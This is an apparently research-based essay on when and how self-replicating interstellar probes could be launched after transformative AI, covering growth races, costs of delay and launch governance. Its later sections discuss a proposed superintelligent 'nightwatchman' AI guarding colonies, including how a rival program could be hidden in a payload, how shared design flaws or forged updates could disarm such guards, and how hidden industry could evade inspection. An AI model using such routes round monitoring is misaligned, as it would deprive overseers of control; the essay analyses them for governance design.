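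The time to the first launch depends on the payload's mass. If a 30-gram payload works, a probe that does its own braking needs so little power to launch that several actors might send one long before anyone controlled the Sun's energy. If the payload weighs 500 tonnes, launching it needs a sizeable swarm, and Stone's argument is much stronger.

In the Sun stage, he thinks a small head start would grow into a large advantage. A first mover's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years and about 150 times after five. To match a first mover that started with $500 million, a rival starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion. In his illustration of two builders, the first mover has about five times as much energy as the second after about 36 years.

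A rival would not need to match the leader to be able to launch. A launch needs a fixed amount of power, and a rival that spent the same $500 million four years late would reach that amount four years after the leader, if both grew at the same rate. The cost of catching up matters mostly if the leader uses its extra energy to stop the rival. Stone mentions lasers and missiles as possible weapons, though he says it is unclear how an attack would work.

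Stone suspects that a rare material, such as one used in onboard computers, would limit growth more than the time it takes to build collectors. If so, a leader that already owned the best asteroids could also slow everyone else without attacking them. In his story, one or two mining companies get a lead of about five years this way.

He also suggests that an actor could place its collectors nearer the Sun and shade a rival's. The rival would then move its own closer, and so on, until the collectors melted or cost too much to cool. If that happened, the actor with the best design might end up with nearly all the light.

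Shading rivals' collectors would do very little at the time of the first launches. A swarm that can power a million light probes intercepts about one four-millionth of the Sun's light, so it would take only that share from a rival farther out. Shading one particular collector wouldn't work well either. Because the Sun is a wide disc, a shade halfway from the Sun to the collector would have to be about 700,000 kilometres across, half the Sun's width. It would also orbit faster than its target and soon move out of line. Shading could decide who owns a nearly complete swarm, but it couldn't keep others from launching before then.

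### Whether growth on Earth settles it first

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, doubts that the Sun stage adds much. In an exchange with Stone, he guessed that industry has so much room to grow on Earth that one actor could become dominant without going to space. Stone accepted that this might be right.

Davidson sets out the economics in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If growth is exponential, a country with eight times another's output keeps eight times as much. If larger economies grow faster, the gap widens. He illustrates this with

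Y = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y is output after time t, Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. Suppose one bloc has 60% of world output and the rest of the world has 40%, and the two stop trading. By the time the bloc has grown 500-fold, which is about nine doublings and roughly the Earth's limit, the others have only tripled. The bloc then has about 99.6% of world output.

A country needs more than half of world output for this to work, since the others could otherwise trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson thinks a similar rise during the AI transition would put the United States at about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

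Davidson is most convinced by the objection that technology spreads. Most factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by running German factories, for example, than by leaving them idle. The new robots would then be in Germany. Stopping this would take a large, well-coordinated effort, and companies that cooperated would lose money. He ends up unsure whether a leader could do it.

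One reply in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* is that people leak and spy at a human pace, so if a leader's progress sped up a hundredfold, copying would not speed up to match. This is a good answer about theft but a less convincing one about trade, because a company that sells its AI abroad delivers the capability itself, as fast as its customers can use it.

Space matters in Davidson's account mainly because it could make a lead last. A leader on Earth eventually runs into physical limits, and the others catch up. But if the leader claims most of the solar system's resources while it is ahead, the others can't catch up. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

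Even a single company might outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and machines. To overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion within nine months, it would have to double that stock every month, reaching $512 trillion. He first guessed that growth would not be that fast right after human-level AI, but later called it more plausible because the company would by then have the much better AI that follows a burst of software progress.

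*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies, one of which has a head start of 3 to 24 months. The follower eventually caught up in about 20% of thousands of simulated runs, however long the head start was. In 39% to 62% of runs the leader was at least 100 times richer after 20 years, and longer head starts made this more common. In the remaining runs the leader was on average about 30% richer.

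Sytsma drew each input evenly from a very wide range because nobody knows its true value, so these shares aren't probabilities. The split is still informative because intermediate outcomes were uncommon. A 30% gap is less than half a doubling, so the follower could launch almost as soon as the leader, while a hundredfold gap is nearly seven doublings. In 96% of the runs that ended with such a gap, better AI directly sped up further AI progress. In the rest, the gap opened more slowly and the follower had more time to respond.

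Kokotajlo accepts that a one-year delay in starting would be decisive, but he expects rivals to have the same technology and so thinks none of them would wait. With growth that fast, waiting a year would be like the United States choosing not to grow for a century. Moorhouse's interview with Binder makes the related argument that competition makes it hard for any country to stick to slow growth. Stone replied that a weaker country might put everything into space while its rivals kept building on Earth, particularly if those rivals were busy competing for survival.

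If everyone starts together, the gap depends on how large each economy is and how fast it grows. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of one country growing by 150% a year and another by 100%. After ten years the faster one is about nine times larger, but the slower one doubles every year, so it reaches the same size only about three years later. When the faster country finishes its 21st doubling, the slower one is about five years behind.

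Secrecy would be another way to get ahead. Stone imagines a company that poses as an asteroid miner while it builds a swarm. Its collectors would be thin and hard to see edge-on, or they could sit on the far side of the Sun. He is only about 20% sure that anyone could do this, and he doesn't think it would work for long. One commenter objected that most of the technology doesn't exist yet, and that an effort larger than the Apollo programme would be conspicuous.

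The physics supports the commenter. A collector has to face the Sun to work, so it can't stay edge-on to the Earth as both of them move. The array for a single light launch would also give off roughly as much heat as a 240-kilometre asteroid at the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the array for a million launches would give off about 70 times as much as Jupiter. Either would be hard to miss with an infrared telescope. Disguising an array's purpose would be much easier than hiding it, because data centres and mines in space need power too.

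### Three ways the capability could spread

Different actors would reach the power needed for a launch at different times. Suppose a leading country has a quarter of the world's industry and a smaller country has 1%, as nearly twenty countries do now, measured by energy use. If each uses a tenth of its power for launches, the leader can launch one light probe a year after about 6 doublings, and the smaller country after about 10.7. The difference of 4.7 doublings is the same for any payload, provided both countries grow at the same rate.

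The next table adds the steps that growth does not shorten, which take a total of 25, 13 and 5 years in the three versions. The last column assumes that a few leading powers hold back technology, so the smaller countries take twice as long to double.

| Years after transformative AI | A leader can launch | Many can launch, if technology spreads freely | Many can launch, if a few rivals hold it back |
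|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 43 | 57 | 89 |
| Middle | 19 | 24 | 34 |
| Fast | 5½ | 6 | 7 |

With wide diffusion, the window lasts about 24 years in the middle version. The same leader would need about 39 years to launch a million probes within a year. Many countries could therefore each send a few probes well before any of them could send a great many. By then the world's industry would have outgrown the Earth, and part of it would have to be in space.

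The payload could lengthen the window a lot. If a working design needs 50-tonne probes with magnetic sails, and a hundred of them to be sure that one arrives, launching takes ten more doublings and the window grows from 24 years to 34. With a 500-tonne payload, it grows to 48 years.

If a few rivals stay level with one another, the date of the leader's first launch matters less than how long the rivals can keep everyone else behind. In the middle version, they have 34 years before many others can launch, and each year they delay the others' start adds another. In the fast version, growth puts the rivals only about 15 months ahead of smaller countries, so their lead would depend mostly on who got capable AI and launcher designs, and when.

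If one actor becomes dominant, the window may never close, though the leader itself could launch after about 19 years in the middle version.

Robots and factories would show which case is under way sooner than rockets would. On Forethought's podcast about the physical economy, Davidson and MacAskill raise the possibility of a country losing the race to advanced AI and still winning the industrial one. Forethought adds that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. So having the best AI model doesn't fully show who is ahead.

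One actor is probably heading for dominance if its share of the world's robots and factories passes half and keeps rising. In that case, limits on chip exports would widen to cover AI services and robots, and one owner would control most of the industry in space. SpaceX's lead in launches is a reason to watch companies as well as countries. Sytsma recommends tracking how fast each side puts AI to work, how much it invests in hardware and how much its AI improves through use. If the gap between the leader's growth and its rivals' widens each year on these measures, its early lead is reinforcing itself.

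If two or three rival powers were evenly matched, they would have similar numbers of robots and similar growth rates, and would withhold technology from everyone else. If the technology spread widely, foreign factories would run on imported AI, many countries would make robots that build other robots, and companies would sell mining equipment and launches to any customer who could pay. Davidson expects a good deal of this spread by default, because the companies involved would profit from it.

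## Weighing the cost of waiting against the pull to race

If many countries could launch within a few years of one another, each would have to choose between launching immediately and waiting. Humanity as a whole would lose almost nothing by waiting even a thousand years, but one country could lose a great deal if it waited and its rivals went first.

### What everyone loses by waiting

As space expands, more galaxies move beyond our reach. Light leaving today can reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light-years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light-year every year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the reachable volume shrinks by about three parts in 16.5 billion each year, or 1 in 5.5 billion. Ord counts 17.5 billion galaxies inside the limit, so about three become unreachable each year. Counting only bright galaxies, as Armstrong and Sandberg did, gives a little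 over one a year, but the same fraction is lost.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 in 550 million | about 30 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5.5 million | about 3,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,500 | about 3 million |
| 50 million years | about 1% | about 175 million |
| 1 billion years | about 20% | about 3.5 billion |

Ord finds that the shares are much the same for slower probes. In *The precipice* (2020) he argues on these grounds against "a grand strategy of haste". A year's wait is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. Raising probe speed from 80% to 99% of c would put more than five times as many galaxies in reach, which by this measure alone would justify waiting billions of years.

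Stars also burn fuel during any delay. A star like the Sun has about 5 billion years left, so a year's delay wastes about one part in 5 billion of its remaining light. That would roughly double the loss from waiting if settlers could use only starlight. The effect would be much smaller if they could get energy from matter directly. Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy.

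These figures assume that dark energy, which drives the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density, but cosmologists now have reasons to doubt that. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) reports evidence that dark energy changes over time, and chance alone would produce evidence this strong less than once in 300 tries. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) describes a 20-year galaxy survey whose final results also do not quite fit the standard theory. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a remote possibility that the universe will eventually collapse.

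None of this means a decade's delay would lose much. The reachable radius shrinks by one light-year a year whichever theory is right, because light travels that far in a year, but the theories differ on how large the radius is. If dark energy fades, the radius is larger and a delay loses a smaller share of the reachable galaxies. If it fades enough, no galaxy ever becomes unreachable. A few decades would matter only if the radius were thousands of times smaller than Ord's figure.

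Other civilisations would not change the answer much either. Suppose one began expanding a billion light-years away at the same time as humanity, and both spread at close to the speed of light. Each year of human delay would move the meeting point half a light-year closer to us, and humanity would lose about three billionths of the space on that side.

### Why one actor might hurry anyway

A country cares about its own share as well as the total. Ten years of delay reduces the total by about 30 galaxies, but a country whose rivals arrived first everywhere could end up with none.

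The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out where such a race might lead. In his model, settlers spread from star to star. Each colony grows for a while and then launches seeds towards empty stars, and some of them survive the trip. The average number of new colonies that each one founds at the front of the wave is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources available for seeds at launch, C is the cost of one seed and A is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive.

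A colony that waits longer has more resources and founds more colonies. But if G is above 1 at the front, some colonies could launch sooner and found fewer colonies without their line dying out. Their descendants would reach the empty stars first and take over the front. Launches get earlier until G falls to 1, when each colony uses all its resources to found a single successor.

Suppose each hop is 10 light-years and seeds travel at 50% of c, so a flight takes 20 years. Patient colonies grow for 100 years and found two colonies each, while hurried ones launch after 50 years and found one. After 840 years, the patient settlers have made seven hops and have 128 colonies in their latest generation. The hurried settlers have made twelve hops and have only one colony in theirs, but it is 50 light-years further out, with nobody ahead of it.

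The race also favours tougher seeds. If an ordinary seed has a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving a trip, a seed that can penetrate twice as far has a one-in-a-million chance. Hanson therefore values a million of the tougher seeds as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

Hanson's argument assumes that nobody enforces claims to empty stars and that whoever lands first keeps the star. It also assumes that colonies have different aims and are free to act on them, and that the wave of settlement lasts many generations, long enough for the lineages that hurry to take over. Hanson ignores differences in how hard stars are to defend. If attackers could easily seize a settled star, landing first would be worth much less. If someone could enforce claims, arriving early would bring no right to keep anything. In *Rapacious hardscrapple frontier*, Hanson (2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly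 our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

The argument is weaker for travel between galaxies. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that settlers who send probes straight to distant galaxies go through few generations, so competition has less time to shape them. Hanson's model fits better inside a galaxy, where settlers could travel among billions of stars.

Hanson also showed, though only in two cases, that settlers do best to hold back their seeds until growth at home slows, because a fast-growing colony can soon launch many more. He concludes that settlers with these competitive aims would not leave the solar system until economic growth rates had stopped rising and begun to fall. If industry doubled every year, even settlers racing one another would therefore have a reason to wait.

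### How soon a faster probe catches up

A slow probe's head start rarely lasts. If it leaves d years early at speed v₁, a later probe with speed v₂ draws level after

t = d × v₁ / (v₂ − v₁)

years. A probe at 50% of c with a ten-year lead is five light-years away when a 99% probe sets off. The gap closes by 0.49 light-years a year, so the faster probe passes it after about ten years. If the early probe travels at 99% and the later one at 99.9%, the gap is 9.9 light-years and closes by only 0.009 a year, so catching up takes 1,100 years.

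Sandberg uses the same reasoning to decide when waiting for a better probe pays off. It does if

L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

where L is the distance in light-years, d is the wait in years and the speeds are fractions of c. The table shows how large a head start the slower probe would need to arrive first at Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away, or at a galaxy a billion light-years away.

| Slower and faster probe | Time to catch up after a ten-year lead | Head start needed for Andromeda | Head start needed at a billion light-years |
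|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 99% of c | 10 years | 2.5 million years | 990 million years |
| 80% and 99% | 42 years | 600,000 years | 240 million years |
| 99% and 99.9% | 1,100 years | 23,000 years | 9 million years |
| 99.9% and 99.99% | 11,000 years | 2,300 years | 900,000 years |

The last column leaves out the expansion of space, which slows the slower probe more and would make the head starts longer.

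Launching a slow probe early secures very little. With a ten-year lead, a probe travelling at 50% of the speed of light beats one travelling at 99% only to stars within about ten light-years, and there are only about ten star systems that close. A head start matters more when two actors launch at almost the same speed, but over a billion light-years, a probe that is faster by one part in 100 million still makes up ten years.

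Arriving ten years early would not secure a whole galaxy either. In a galaxy the size of the Milky Way, about 100,000 light-years across, a second probe could land on the far side and settle about half the stars before the first probe's descendants reached them.

Recalling a fast probe is much harder than overtaking a slow one. Even a radio message would take 990 years to catch a probe that left ten years earlier at 99% of c. An interceptor at 99.9% of c would take 1,100 years and need about three and a half times as much energy per kilogram as the probe. It wouldn't need to slow down, because hitting the probe at a relative speed of 82% of c would destroy it, but it would have to find a tiny object more than a thousand light-years from home.

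A faster probe could instead go straight to the destination and wait. One travelling at 99.9% of light speed would reach Andromeda about 23,000 years before the 99% probe it was sent to stop. This doesn't work if the stray probe already travels at the highest possible speed. In a March 1998 email about his model, Hanson said that the cost of catching settlers who slip ahead of the wave grows roughly exponentially with their lead.

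### Sandberg on the best speed and time to launch

Sandberg assumes a civilisation that can turn matter into energy without losses, so his results are upper limits. An actor with a fixed stock of matter has to divide it between building probes and powering them. If a fraction f goes into probes, they leave at

v = c × √(1 − f²)

If half the matter goes into probes and the rest powers them, the probes travel at 87% of c, and if only a tenth goes into probes, they travel at 99.5%. To minimise the time until the last galaxy has a probe, Sandberg sends the fastest probes to the farthest galaxies, so that all the probes arrive together. If the fastest ones travel at close to c, about 27% of the matter goes into probes.

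Dust and gas limit how fast a probe can usefully go. Sandberg estimates that gas would heat the front of a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light. A metre-long cylinder with a front of one square centimetre could reach about 99.995%. Over a billion light-years, the cube would need a head start of more than 3 million years to arrive first, so a better design matters far more than an earlier launch.

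Sandberg finds that if two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the richer one wins. It sends the same probes to the same galaxies and uses its extra energy to make them a little faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets, but the richer one could do that too. So the poorer group's best chance is a surprise, perhaps a secret early launch. Even that is unlikely to work unless its probes are already close to the top speed.

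Once probes reach the top speed, extra energy can't make them faster. Groups can then compete only by launching earlier or sending more probes, which Sandberg compares to buying lottery tickets. Some might launch probes that will probably fail. He suggests rational rivals would wait until their technology had matured, but waiting would favour the richer group and give the poorer one a reason to go early.

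A group can also gain by collecting resources on the way. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group uses 80% of the solar system's resources to reach a target 200 light-years away at 83% of c, which takes 240 years. Its rival can reach only 55% of c, so going directly would take 361 years. If the rival first spends between 7 and 40 years gathering resources from nearby stars, it can arrive first, in as little as 214 years.

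The example assumes that settlers can use those resources at once. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that they would need about 40 years, a delay that would ruin the plan over 200 light-years but hardly matter over millions. The nearest stars might therefore be worth racing for, and a ten-year lead also helps most there.

Sandberg doesn't expect a race to use up much of the universe, though Hanson feared it would. By Sandberg's formula, one solar mass could send about 54,000 tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe. (His paper gives a tenth of that, apparently by mistake.) But he warns that settlers who lose contact before agreeing on rules could waste a great deal by fighting early wars or using resources too soon. Using them early would be wasteful because, he estimates, a given amount of energy could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing in the far future, when the universe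 is much colder.

### The case for a long wait

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues for delay because it keeps options open. Almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and he doesn't think anyone yet has the wisdom to decide how to use them. He suggests restrictions ranging from bans to shared norms, some of which could be set to take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of the Earth's.

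Some philosophers propose a much longer wait, called the long reflection. Once humanity was safe from extinction, it would work out what it valued before taking irreversible steps such as settling other galaxies. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, collects suggested lengths, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's million years. Waiting 500 years would lose about 1 in 11 million of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a million years would lose 1 in 5,500. If the extra time prevented even a small mistake in every settled galaxy, it would easily be worth that loss.

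Waiting would also give people time to learn which hazards exist. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) lists dangers that could destroy a civilisation spread across a galaxy. One is vacuum decay, in which a bubble of a more stable state of empty space would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Stone guesses a 50% chance that physics allows this, and a 20% chance for strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. He also guesses that his list contains fewer than half of the real dangers.

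In a sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, Stone quotes Ord's explanation of why spreading out would not help against a danger that nobody can defend against. If 100 billion star systems each independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster per century, the galaxy would have about a hundred disasters a century.

Stone concludes that such a disaster is almost certain eventually, but this holds only if the chance stays above zero in each system. For vacuum decay, the chance would be zero if the laws of physics rule it out, and better physics could settle whether they do before anyone launches. Forethought makes a similar case for waiting until technology is close to its limits, because designers would then know which dangers the nightwatchman on each probe must guard against.

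### The case against

The loss from a pause depends much more on whether it ends than on how long it lasts. A permanent ban would give up every galaxy beyond our own, so a pause with a 1% chance of becoming permanent would lose as much, on average, as a delay of 50 million years. Such a pause is worthwhile only if its benefits outweigh that 1% risk.

Disasters at home matter in the same way. If people confined to the solar system faced a 0.1% risk of extinction every century, a thousand-year pause would carry a risk of about 1%. One commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggests sending early probes in many directions as insurance, because a disaster here might never catch them. That could protect against war or disease, but it would help much less against vacuum decay. A bubble that formed ten years after launch would catch a probe travelling at 99% of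 light speed in 990 years, and would eventually reach every galaxy the probe could.

Enforcing a long pause would also require an authority strong enough to control every launch site for centuries. That authority might itself become a danger, or refuse to let the pause end. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* criticises the idea as a plan for stagnation. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), which is sympathetic to markets and democracy, argues that supporters of such plans neglect tools from economics, political science and law, and that using these tools makes bad futures look less likely, which would weaken the reason to wait.

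Restrictions on space resources would also affect much more than launches. MacAskill estimates that an agreement not to seize them would lower the ceiling on industrial growth by a factor of about a billion. He welcomes that as a way to slow a dangerous industrial explosion, but if the agreement never ended, people would lose the benefits of that growth.

He proposes commitments that expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network, began with interim agreements, and negotiations for permanent ones started five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States. An expiry date would make a permanent ban less likely, but everyone would know the date in advance and could prepare to launch that day.

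Countries might also break the pause. MacAskill describes slowing AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that speeds up while its rival holds back could leap ahead. He is fairly hopeful that the leading powers could cooperate, since each would probably detect cheating by the others and could respond. The same should apply to launches, because large launchers and the industry behind them would be hard to hide.

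How much a country gains by cheating depends on what the pause covers. If it covers only launches, rivals can keep improving their probes. A country that broke the pause with probes travelling at 99% of light speed would reach Andromeda after any rival that launched at 99.9% within the next 23,000 years. If the pause also stopped research and industrial growth, the cheat could build up a lead in power and technology before the others restarted. It might then use that power to stop them from launching, even if they had designed faster probes.

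## Setting up control before anyone can launch alone

Rivals will keep a pause only if they expect to notice anyone preparing a launch and know in advance who can approve one. Governments would have to agree that nobody launches yet, monitor the equipment a launch needs, decide who may license one, set the rules every probe carries, and leave a way to revise those rules. The leader becomes able to launch 5½, 19 or 43 years after transformative AI in the fast, middle and slow versions, and the ban and monitoring have to work before then. The other tasks can take longer if the ban holds.

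### A ban on launches for now

A ban has to say which spacecraft it covers. Forethought argues that probes pose no threat if they travel very slowly or carry no self-replicating machinery. Probes become dangerous once they could win a race for territory or are advanced enough to cause a galaxy-scale disaster, and nobody yet knows where that threshold lies. A ban on flights to other galaxies would be too narrow, because an actor could send a self-replicating probe to a nearby star and launch from there. A safer rule would cover every self-replicating machine that leaves the solar system, whatever its speed, while still allowing ordinary science missions.

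The Outer Space Treaty, the basis of space law since 1967, has no such rule. According to GIS Reports' *Who will own outer space?*, it prohibits "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies. The treaty relies mostly on goodwill for enforcement. An amendment binds only the countries that accept it, and any country can leave with a year's notice. If a country's industry doubled every month, its industry could grow about 4,000-fold during that year, so a launch ban would need much stricter terms for leaving.

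A government that planned to launch would probably dispute the terms of the ban before it built anything. It might ask for an exemption for scientific missions, or refuse to agree on what counts as self-replication. Other governments should treat either as an early warning.

### Monitoring power, launchers and factories

Power is the easiest thing to monitor. One light fission launch takes about 31 trillion watts for a year. SpaceX's million planned satellites would use 0.12 trillion watts, eight doublings short of that. If every space installation above one trillion watts had to accept foreign inspectors, an installation just reaching that threshold would still be five doublings short of a launch. Inspectors would have five years of warning if industry doubled every year, or five months if it doubled every month. A threshold ten times lower would add about three doublings of warning, but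 ordinary data-centre fleets would then need inspecting too.

Because a launch programme could look like a data centre, inspectors would also need to know where the power goes. If a fleet of collectors produced far more power than its known customers used, that would be a sign that the monitoring was failing.

A shorter launcher needs more power. Cutting the 100-gravity track to a hundredth of its length would take a hundred times the power. The shortened launcher would draw roughly 15,000 times the world's average power consumption for half an hour. Anyone who built a short launcher to avoid attention would therefore need an enormous energy store, which inspectors could look for.

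Self-replicating machines are the hardest to monitor because a 30-gram payload fits in a pocket. Tests would be easier to detect, since the makers would have to let a machine grow into a factory weighing hundreds of tonnes. Until someone makes computer chips off Earth, inspectors could also track chip shipments to space factories.

The *AI 2040* scenario has a similar scheme for AI. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both countries inspect. Preparing the inspection technology would take one or two years, and the plan's designers expect to find 98.5% of chips. The scenario also confines AI-driven industrial growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

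Those zones are the better model for launches, because only a few companies make advanced chips, whereas automated factories could soon build more factories almost anywhere. Even a small gap in monitoring would matter a lot. A country that hid 1.5% of the world's power supply and used all of it for a launch could send a light probe after about seven doublings. A leader with a quarter of the world's industry that used a tenth of its power for launches would need six. Inspectors would therefore have to keep looking for hidden industry after the first count.

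### Who may license a launch

The Outer Space Treaty requires each country to authorise and supervise its own companies' activity in space, so a company with a permissive government could launch without any other government's approval. National rules can also encourage companies to launch quickly. *Space governance problem profile* notes that American satellite operators who deploy a constellation too slowly risk losing the right to launch the rest.

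In the earlier example of twenty countries, each with a 5% chance of launching against the others' wishes, requiring two countries to approve a launch would cut the risk from 64% to 26%, and requiring three would cut it to under 8%. Requiring unanimity would best prevent reckless launches, but it could block sensible ones forever. If each country had an 80% chance of supporting a sensible launch, all twenty would agree only about 1% of the time, while a simple majority would almost always support it. Even if countries influence one another, a majority vote looks better than either unanimity or national licences.

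No existing body could hold such a vote. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, proposes a conference of the parties for the Outer Space Treaty, a regular meeting like the one held under the climate convention. Its members would already disagree about who may take what in space. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan already license the extraction of space resources (The Guardian, 2025). Under the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles, extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". China and Russia have declined to join, and the Stimson Center's *The booming wild west space economy faces a rules deficit* notes that such rules don't work "if only your friends stop at red lights".

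A body that controlled every launch could itself become dangerous. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* warns that once human labour has lost its value, one person could in principle control the military and the whole economy. One safeguard would be to bar the licensing body from owning launchers or running inspections. The system would be failing if a country licensed a replicating probe under its own law, or if space companies started moving to countries outside the agreement.

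### The nightwatchman

Governments at home could not police a settled galaxy. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's point that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia. A radio message to the nearest star takes more than four years.

In August 2026 Forethought proposed that every probe leaving the solar system carry a nightwatchman, a superintelligent AI that would enforce a short list of universal rules at the destination. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends against attack. The supplement on space governance in *AI 2040* had briefly mentioned the idea earlier.

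Forethought wants to prevent three harms that a single star system could inflict on the rest. Settlers could waste resources in a race for territory. Somebody could trigger a disaster such as vacuum decay, and Forethought cites Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that anyone could ever do so deliberately. A cruel civilisation could also create enormous suffering, and if defence is easier than attack, its neighbours could not stop it. Any one star system is unlikely to cause these harms, but there would be a great many of them, drifting apart culturally, and Forethought thinks some almost certainly would, unless physics rules the disaster out.

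The nightwatchman would stop the colony from doing anything on the prohibited list. It would let a new probe leave only if the probe carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed the limits on racing, so the rules would spread as fast as the settlers. To enforce these rules, it would probably have to audit how the colony used its computers and other resources.

A nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between people in different star systems if they asked it to. Suppose someone on Earth agrees to use some resources as a partner in Andromeda wishes, in return for the same promise. If the partner cheats, the news takes 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and the person there will have kept the bargain all that time. A nightwatchman at each end could check that both sides keep the deal. Forethought is less sure that nightwatchmen should collect taxes to pay for public goods, such as scientific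 research or defence against aliens.

All this requires the nightwatchman to stay stronger than the colony it guards. It would monitor industry as it grew and check that every new superintelligent AI either shared its aims or could not interfere. A guard with fixed equipment would soon fall behind a fast-growing colony, so the nightwatchman would have to control the first factory and keep control as the factory multiplied.

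Adding an AI need not make the payload much heavier. An AI with 100 trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, would weigh about two millionths of a gram if stored as densely as data in DNA. But someone could hide a rival program just as easily. Inspectors would have to watch each payload being made, because checking a finished one might not reveal what was in it. A country that refused to let others watch would be giving a clear warning.

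Forethought says it would be unwise to send the probes first and the nightwatchmen later, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower nightwatchmen that arrive late. No nightwatchman could overtake a stray probe already travelling at the highest possible speed. The design therefore has to be ready before the first launch.

### Where a nightwatchman could fail

Forethought concedes that its proposal would lock in the rules the nightwatchmen enforced. Rules that were too broad and hard to change could block moral progress. If they were too narrow, people would find loopholes, and if they were too easy to change, people could rewrite them. Forethought would settle the final version only after careful reflection. It argues that its plan may be close to the least lock-in that still avoids catastrophe, since the alternatives include filling the universe with one way of life or letting a wise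 AI make every important decision.

A flaw shared by every copy would be another serious problem. If each design had a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw and every colony used the same one, there would be a 1% chance that every colony was exposed at once. With ten designs, each guarding a tenth of the colonies, the chance that at least one was flawed would be about 10%. Using ten designs would still be better if the damage stayed local, because each flaw would affect only a tenth of the colonies. It would be worse if one unguarded colony could start vacuum decay, because a flaw in any of the ten designs could then destroy everything.

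Forethought accepts this as an inherent trade-off, but part of it might be avoidable. If every probe carried three designs that acted only when two of them agreed, the chance of failure would fall to about 0.03%, provided their flaws were independent. A mistake in the rules would still affect all three.

The nightwatchman would also need to monitor a great deal, plausibly every large industrial site in each star system. Forethought admits that this would make the future worse for people who care strongly about privacy or self-determination. It suggests matching the monitoring to the danger. Monitoring for vacuum decay would have to be almost perfect, but a few people avoiding galactic taxes would do little harm.

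How close to perfect each nightwatchman must be depends on how many colonies there are. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. If settlers reached 17.5 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, there would be nearly 2 × 10²¹ nightwatchmen, one per star. To keep the expected number of failures to 0.01, each could have at most about a 6 in 10²⁴ chance of failing. No test could demonstrate a failure rate that low, so the assurance would have to come from mathematical proofs, backups and error correction.

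Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could eventually switch themselves off. They would wait until settlers had reached every available star system and, ideally, until space had expanded so much that nothing, including a disaster, could pass between galaxies. Two groups of galaxies that are 10 million light-years apart today would take more than 100 billion years to lose contact. But the smallest stars burn for trillions of years, so most lives might still come after the shutdown and be free of surveillance.

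This assumes that dark energy keeps its strength. If it fades, galaxies might never lose contact, and there might never be a safe time to switch off. Stars within a galaxy stay in contact either way, so a rogue system could still destroy its own galaxy after the switch-off. Forethought acknowledges that nothing would then prevent extreme suffering.

Forethought would not trust any government with this power today, because tools for finding terrorists also find political dissidents. It expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably stay within a precise remit, but it would probably oppose the plan without a guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

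Nobody can give that guarantee for today's most capable models, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. In the best case Astral Codex Ten describes for the *AI 2040* scenario, researchers replace these models with a more mathematical kind of AI that they can prove things about. If nobody manages this before anyone can launch alone, governments would have to choose between a longer ban, unguarded launches and guards they can't verify. If designers offered test results instead of proofs, that would be a sign that the work was behind schedule.

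### Changing the rules after launch

Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to accept updates from legitimate authorities. If people voted for a new prohibition, or a scientist discovered another way to destroy the universe, the authorities would send an update to every settled system. It would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and the most distant settlements would eventually be out of range. Forethought thinks scientists should have identified any new dangers before expansion begins, so it doesn't expect to need updates about them. Most revision would therefore have to happen before the probes leave.

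The senders would also need a way to prove that an update was genuine, and it would have to stay secure for millions of years. Anyone who could forge an update could disarm every nightwatchman that received it. Defining a vote would also be hard, because people who can copy themselves, or raise large numbers of like-minded descendants, could outvote everyone else. Governments would need to settle who counts as a voter before the first update.

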